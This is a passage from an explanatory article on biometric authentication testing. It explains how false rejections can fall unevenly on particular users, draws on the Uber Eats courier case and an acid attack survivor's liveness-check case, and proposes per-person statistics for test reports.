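| Classifier | FRR | Errors per person | Gini, false rejects | Gini, false accepts | Gini by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.50% | 2.2 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Support vector machine | 0.64% | 2.8 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| Random forest | 0.91% | 4.0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Nearest neighbours | 2.39% | 10.5 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
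| Decision tree | 4.99% | 22 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Naive Bayes | 36.62% | 161 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.03 |

False rejects do not show this trade-off. Chance alone would put the neural network's coefficient 0.09 above the random forest's, but the actual gap is 0.02. The support vector machine also beat the random forest on average, and it had the most even false rejects of the six classifiers. The three least accurate classifiers are the furthest above the chance level, so their errors differ most clearly from person to person.

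For false accepts, the neural network's lower error count may not fully explain why its errors are more uneven. If people's true error rates were equally uneven under both classifiers, and followed a gamma distribution that gives the random forest its coefficient of 0.40, the neural network's coefficient would be about 0.45 because it makes fewer errors. It was actually 0.55. With only 20 people, chance alone moves such a coefficient by about 0.06 in either direction, so a gap of 0.10 is weak evidence of a real difference. The support vector machine's 0.61 also suggests one, but it is not independent confirmation, because both classifiers used the same windows. The most accurate classifiers may misread signals from only a few people's hands, and always mistake them for the same few people.

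Even if that is so, users are not necessarily safer with the random forest. Multiplying the average by (1 + G) again gives the expected error rate of the worse-off of two random users. For false rejects, this is 0.71% with the neural network and 1.27% with the random forest; for false accepts, it is about 0.05% and 0.07%. An individual user could still do worse with the neural network, but the published figures do not show that anyone did.

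### Personal thresholds and captures from one sitting

*SoK* gives a second argument against the neural network. The researchers calculated the threshold, on a scale from 0 to 1, at which each person's FAR and FRR would be equal. With the neural network, 14 of the 20 people had thresholds below 0.1 or above 0.7, compared with two people with the random forest. They regard these extreme thresholds as a risk for those people.

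An extreme threshold is not itself an error, however. If the neural network gives Ann's own windows scores of 0.99 and everyone else's 0.01, any threshold in between works perfectly, so it makes no difference to her whether the calculation returns 0.05 or 0.9. The threshold matters for people whose scores overlap with impostors' scores, because a common threshold could reject one person too often and let impostors in as another. Those mistakes would raise the error rates under a common rule, but the neural network's rates under that rule were the lowest of the six.

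The ranking of the two classifiers also depends on window length. With windows of 500 packets instead of 50, the random forest had the lower average FRR, at about 2.6% compared with about 3.5% for the neural network.

All the error rates are probably lower than they would be in real use. The researchers used ten-fold cross-validation with only four captures per person, so windows from the same five seconds must have ended up in both the training and the test data. Georgiev and colleagues tested this kind of mixing on touch data and got an EER of 6.4% when they picked training swipes at random from all sessions, compared with about 10% when they trained and tested on separate sessions. Eberz found that random selection cut the EER by up to 80% in some datasets but hardly changed how the errors were distributed, so the Gini coefficients may be more reliable than the averages.

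The Wi-Fi data cannot show whether the same people would have trouble again. The fifth capture would allow a split-half test, but the neural network made only about 11 errors, which is too few for one. The test also included no impostors unknown to the system, because every hand belonged to someone it had trained on.

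## What testing rules ask for, and whom the reported figures miss

Volunteers in the touch and Wi-Fi studies lost nothing when a system rejected them. But when a biometric check controls access to work or a bank account, a wrongly rejected person may have to prove that the system made the mistake. People have repeatedly complained that face checks in real use wrongly rejected them, and the causes are clearer in some cases than in others.

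### The courier and the "continued mismatches"

Pa Edrissa Manjang, a black courier, began delivering for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire in November 2019. The company later made couriers take selfies in its app, which it checked against their profile photos. In 2021 it removed him from the platform and told him it had found "continued mismatches", according to *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog*, a press release from Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission. He sued for race discrimination with funding from the commission and his union. Uber restored his access after four and a half months, and the two sides settled in March 2024. The law firm BCLP (2024) points out that, because of the settlement, no tribunal tested whether the software was racially biased.

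It is disputed whether the software ever failed to recognise Manjang. The Employment Tribunal's preliminary judgment in *Mr P E Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd* (2022) sets out Uber's account, in which human reviewers made the only mistaken rejection. Couriers could choose between a computer check and human reviewers. Manjang completed 43 checks between September 2020 and April 2021. He chose the computer for 36 and passed them all, and chose human reviewers for the other seven and failed one, in December 2020. Uber later looked at that photo again and decided that it was dark but probably showed him.

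His lawyers replied that Uber's data left out photos the app had refused and asked him to retake. An Uber witness said these refusals were not failures, because no check had taken place and they could not lead to deactivation. The two sides were in effect disagreeing about what counts as an attempt. The false reject rate (FRR) includes attempts in which the sensor captures nothing usable. Uber's tally left them out, so a courier could have a perfect record of computer checks even if the app refused their photos half the time.

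Even taken at face value, 36 passes are weak evidence of one person's error rate. Someone with a true failure rate of 8% would pass 36 independent checks in a row about 5% of the time.

*Mr P A Edrissa Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd* (2023), a later Employment Tribunal ruling in the same case, describes the rule that Uber says caused the deactivation. The rule combined one past failed photo check with four logins whose device, place and time suggested that two people might be sharing the account. According to Silicon UK's *Ex-Driver Sues Uber Eats Over ‘Racist’ Facial Recognition System*, Uber said that automated face verification was not the reason Manjang lost access. But Uber had told him at the time that he had failed a facial recognition check, and the tribunal could find no record of a matching failure. The judge left it to a full hearing to decide how far the face checks had contributed,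 but the case settled before that hearing took place.

The evidence therefore shows that a single doubtful rejection stayed on Manjang's file and counted against him five months later, but not that he was a goat, a person the system often fails to recognise. Uber's general rule at the time was also harsh on people with ordinary error rates, because a second failed check at any later date led to deactivation unless the courier won an appeal. If every check had an independent 1% chance of wrongly failing an honest courier, about 7% of couriers would fail at least twice in 43 checks. If the chance were 0.1%, about one in 1,100 would.

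The number of checks matters as much as the error rate. Manjang was checked five times between 27 and 29 April 2021, and the suspicious logins triggered some of those checks. His union told BBC News that the number of selfies amounted to racial harassment (*Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case*).

### People with facial differences

In July 2023 Pragya Prasun, an acid attack survivor, tried to open an account at a bank branch in India. Staff insisted that she blink for a "live photograph", which her injuries made impossible, NDTV reported. Blinking is a common liveness check, which tests whether the camera is facing a living person rather than a picture or a mask. She would have failed every attempt, however well the software compared faces.

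In April 2025, India's Supreme Court ruled on her petition and issued 20 directions to make digital identity checks accessible (The Week, *'Digital access intrinsic component' SC directs inclusive KYC process for disabled*, 2025). The petitioners also included people with visual impairments, and *Access Denied* (Simte, 2025) says their complaint was about the design of the procedures.

Evidence about how often such failures happen is much weaker. Face Equality International's *Facial Recognition and the Facial Difference Community* (2024) reports a survey of 60 people with conditions such as scars, birthmarks and facial paralysis. Each figure in the table is a share of those who had tried the technology.

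| Technology | Always worked | Worked only occasionally | Never worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passport e-gates | 27% | 23% | 12% |
| Bank and similar secure apps | 21% | 4% | 14% |
| Phone unlocking | 19% | 14% | 8% |

The 12% for whom e-gates never worked were between three and seven people. The campaign group recruited respondents through social media and member organisations, so people with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer. It surveyed no comparison group and warns that respondents often could not tell whether the software had failed to read their face or something else had gone wrong.

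The survey asked each person how consistently the technology worked for them, which a certificate does not report. *Facial Differences and Biometric Identity Check Barriers* (Che, 2026) cites a face verification product with a FIDO Alliance certificate and a laboratory false rejection rate of 0.14%. The certificate gives no separate results for people with facial differences.

A check with an FRR this low could still fail every time for millions of people. Face Equality International cites an estimate of 72 million people with a facial difference, a little under 1% of the world's population. If a check never worked for 12% of them and always worked for everyone else, its average FRR would be about 0.1%, but it would lock out more than eight million people. There is no evidence that the certified product behaves this way, but its average error rate cannot rule it out.

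### What the rules require

Four current documents cover most of what a tester has to report. The FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* apply to components such as the fingerprint sensor in a phone. ISO/IEC 19795-1, the international testing standard, specifies how to measure and report error rates but sets no pass mark. ISO/IEC 19795-10 (2024) adds rules for comparing demographic groups. NIST's SP 800-63B-4 (2025), part of the US digital identity guidelines, specifies which systems online services may use.

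These testing rules rely on averages. To pass FIDO's test, a component must keep its false accept rate below 1 in 10,000 and its false reject rate below a fixed ceiling. The upper end of an 80% confidence interval must be below the limit, not just the measured average. NIST requires a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better and recommends a false non-match rate below 5%. Under ISO/IEC 19795-1, testers are expected to estimate the uncertainty of the rates they publish.

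FIDO requires a mix of ages and genders in the test crew, and NIST asks for similar performance across demographic groups. ISO/IEC 19795-10 goes further by setting requirements for estimating and reporting how much error rates differ between groups.

People who cannot enrol need a separate figure, the failure-to-enrol rate (FTE), which ISO/IEC 19795-1 defines as the share of people for whom the system cannot complete enrolment. Without it, a vendor could improve its FRR by turning difficult people away at the start. In the uneven system, where 1% of people always fail, refusing to enrol those people would cut the FRR from 1% to zero without helping anyone. The standard's generalised rate prevents this by combining both kinds of failure:

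generalised FRR = FTE + (1 − FTE) × FRR

At the Kenyan HIV clinic, counting the seven people who could not enrol raises the rate from 10.7% to 12.7%.

None of the four documents limits the error rate for any single user. A system in which the same 1% of people always fail can meet every numerical limit in them. NIST deals with these people by requiring services to offer an alternative to biometrics.

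### Why ten attempts by one person are not ten pieces of evidence

A confidence interval is reliable only if the tester correctly judges how much information the data contain. If a woman's fingertips are worn, the tester learns little from her second failure after seeing the first, and the same goes for repeated successes by a woman whose fingertips are in good condition.

The correlation ρ, which Schuckers uses for repeated decisions on one person, measures this overlap. If p is the average error rate and each person's attempts are independent given that person's own rate, then

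ρ = variance of the users' true error rates / (p × (1 − p))

Suppose each person makes n attempts. If these were independent, averaging them would divide the variance of a single attempt by n. But each attempt is correlated with the n − 1 others, so the variance of the average is larger by a factor that survey statisticians call the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (n − 1)ρ

Suppose 500 people make 10 attempts each, and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 5,000 attempts give as much information about the average as about 1,350 independent ones (5,000/3.7). If the test found an FRR of 1%, a tester who ignored the correlation would report a 95% interval of about 0.7% to 1.3%. The correct interval is about 0.5% to 1.5%.

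Additional attempts by the same people soon stop helping. The table uses the same ρ of 0.3 throughout.

| People | Attempts each | Total attempts | Equivalent independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 | 2,273 |
| 500 | 10 | 5,000 | 1,351 |
| 500 | 100 | 50,000 | 1,629 |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 163 |

However many attempts 500 people make, they can never provide more information about the average than 500/0.3, or about 1,667, independent attempts.

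The value of 0.3 is only an illustration. Schuckers's comparison of one matcher on two groups of 26 people allows a rough estimate from real data. His interval for the difference between the groups is about 1.4 times as wide as it would be if all 312 decisions per group were independent, which implies a design effect of about 2. With 12 decisions per person, that gives a ρ of about 0.1.

### Resampling people instead of attempts

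A tester does not need to know ρ to get the interval right. The bootstrap, a standard statistical method, estimates uncertainty by drawing many new samples from the data already collected. For a biometric test, the tester

1. draws 500 people at random from the 500 in the test, so that some appear more than once and others not at all;
2. takes all the attempts of each person drawn and calculates the error rate;
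3. repeats this a thousand times or more, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Each new sample keeps a person's attempts together, which preserves the correlation between them. Resampling individual attempts would lose that correlation and make the interval too narrow.

The ten users in the worst-quintile example made 20 errors in 1,000 attempts, and one user made ten of those errors. About 35% of resamples of ten people leave that user out, and the error rate in those resamples averages 1.1% instead of 2%. The user appears at least twice in about 26% of resamples, and the rate averages 2.9% when the user appears exactly twice. The standard error is 0.96 percentage points when the tester resamples people and 0.44 when the tester resamples attempts, which gives a design effect of about 4.7. The design effect is this large, even though ρ is only about 0.04, because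 each person made 100 attempts.

False matches are more complicated because each comparison involves two people. A test with 500 people has 124,750 pairs, but each person appears in 499 of them, so one lamb (a person others are easily mistaken for) can affect hundreds of comparisons. The tester therefore has to resample people and keep only the comparisons among those drawn. FIDO's rules already use a bootstrap that starts by drawing people.

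The bootstrap resamples only the people who were in the test. If 12% of people with facial differences always failed a check, a representative test crew of 500 would contain four or five people with facial differences, and about 59% of such crews would contain nobody who always failed. Every resample of those crews would miss the problem too. If nobody in a crew of 500 always fails, up to about 0.6% of the population could still do so.

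### Group results are averages too

Howard and colleagues proposed a summary of differences between demographic groups called GARBE, the Gini aggregation rate for biometric equitability. It applies the Gini coefficient, with the small-sample correction, to the groups' error rates at one threshold:

GARBE = α × G(FMR) + (1 − α) × G(FNMR)

G(FMR) is the Gini coefficient of the groups' false match rates, G(FNMR) is that of their false non-match rates, and α is a weight between 0 and 1 that reflects how much false matches matter compared with false non-matches.

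Suppose four groups of equal size have FNMRs of 0.5%, 0.5%, 1% and 2%, and all four have the same FMR. G(FNMR) is 0.42 and G(FMR) is 0, so with α at 0.5, GARBE is 0.21. If every group had an FNMR of 1%, GARBE would be 0, the best possible score.

Suppose that in the system with the score of 0.21, everyone in a group has that group's error rate, and attempts are independent. About two people in a million would be locked out after three tries. Now suppose that in the system with the perfect score, 1% of each group always fail and nobody else does. That system would lock out 10,000 people in a million, in equal numbers from each group.

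The variance of per-user error rates is the sum of the variance between groups and the variance within them. GARBE uses only the groups' averages, so it doesn't measure the variance within groups. If the four groups have the unequal FNMRs above, but each person either always fails or always succeeds, the variance between groups is 0.0000375 and the total is 0.0099. Differences between groups therefore account for less than 0.4% of the variation between people.

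Results by group are still necessary. Each group's average draws on many people, so a test can detect a difference between groups even when it records far too few errors to assess individuals. Differences between groups may also amount to unlawful discrimination, as Manjang alleged. BBC News notes that Microsoft had acknowledged that its software, which Uber used, worked less well for people from ethnic minorities.

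A tester can report only on groups that someone has defined. Face Equality International's 60 respondents had such varied conditions that it could not work out which caused the most trouble. It saw hints that skin conditions and faces that move differently might be involved, but too few people had each condition to draw conclusions. A tester who looks for people with many errors would find some of these users without knowing in advance what they have in common.

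### The case for per-person results, and the objections

Most tests are too small to measure an individual's error rate, but measuring how errors are spread across the group takes less data. Suppose 500 people make five attempts on each of two days, and 5% of them fail one attempt in five while the rest never fail. If the tester ranks people on the first day and counts errors on the second, the worst fifth will have about 73% of the errors on average. If everyone had the same 1% error rate, that fifth would have about 20%. With about 25 errors on the second day, chance would typically shift either figure by eight or nine percentage points, so the two cases would be easy to tell apart.

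This stops working at very low error rates. With an FRR of 0.14%, the same test would produce about seven errors. Getting 50 would take about 36,000 attempts, or 3,600 people making ten each. A tester can still report how many people the seven errors came from. Errors spread across seven people suggest bad luck, while seven from one person suggest either a persistent problem or a bad day.

Privacy is a more serious objection when results include personal details. A list of 500 anonymous error counts reveals little, but a table linking each count to age, sex and medical condition could be used to identify people in a small crew. Publishing only the distribution of errors, or reporting on the fifth of users with the most errors as a group, avoids most of this risk.

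Operators have a harder choice about how long to keep their users' images. When Uber reviewed Manjang's failed check in 2021, it said the selfie was no longer available for privacy reasons, so it could not confirm the failure. It later recovered the photo and decided that it probably showed him. An operator that deletes images early can still keep the date, result and reason for each check. Those records are enough to find people who fail repeatedly, but not to settle whether a particular rejection was correct.

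Calculating the spread across people takes almost no extra work, since a tester who resamples by person already has the attempts grouped by person. Bringing the crew back on a second day is expensive, and some volunteers may drop out in between, perhaps including those who had the most trouble. For false matches, the work could be prohibitive because the tester has to compare each template with so many strangers.

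Operators could avoid some of this cost by using their own logs, which may contain hundreds of attempts per user, but they don't know which rejections were mistakes. A courier who fails often may have an unusual face or may be lending out his account, and Uber's rule treated a failed check as evidence of lending. A laboratory test avoids this problem because the tester knows who is in front of the camera.

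Operators also need statistics on difficult users who have another way in, because staffing the alternative depends on how many people will use it and how often. Good alternatives help, and Che notes that Apple lets phone owners turn off the requirement to look at the screen with their eyes open. But some alternatives are hard to reach. One respondent to Face Equality International's survey was locked out of a bank account until the bank's head office turned off face recognition. *A biometric system can be accurate and still fail an accessibility test* (Brown, 2026) includes the ability to recover independently after a failure in its test of accessibility.

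The objections apply most strongly to publishing an error rate for each person and to requiring per-person results for false matches in every test. They apply much less to reporting a few summary figures for false rejections, most of which testers could calculate from data they already collect.

### A minimum report

Four figures would tell a buyer most of what the average FRR leaves out.

1. The average, with a confidence interval from resampling people.
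2. The spread over people, given as the number of people with no errors, one error, two, and so on.
3. The worst fifth's share of the errors, with the ranking and the counting done on different days.
4. The share of people whom the system still refuses after all permitted attempts.

The table gives approximate expected results for three systems with an FRR of 1%, each tested on 500 people who make five attempts on each of two days. The last column assumes that users get three tries.

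| System | 95% interval for the average | People with any errors | People with three or more | Worst fifth's share on the second day | Refused after three tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone fails 1% of attempts | 0.7–1.3% | 48 | 0 | 20% | 0.0001% |
| 5% of people fail 20% of attempts | 0.5–1.5% | 22 | 8 | 73% | 0.04% |
| 1% of people always fail | 0.1–1.9% | 5 | 5 | 100% | 1% |

The third system has the widest interval for its average because only about five people determine the result. Another crew of 500 might easily include two such people or nine.

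For the last figure, the tester should count everyone who tried to use the system, including people who could not enrol or pass the liveness check. Otherwise the figure would leave out someone in Prasun's position. The test must allow the same number of attempts as the system in use. NIST's guidelines allow five consecutive failures, or ten if the system can detect fake samples, before the system must impose a delay or switch to another method. A crew of 500 can reveal a system that refuses 1% of people, but not one that refuses 0.04%, or an average of one person in 2,500. If nobody in the crew is refused, the tester should report the upper limit of 0.6% instead of zero.
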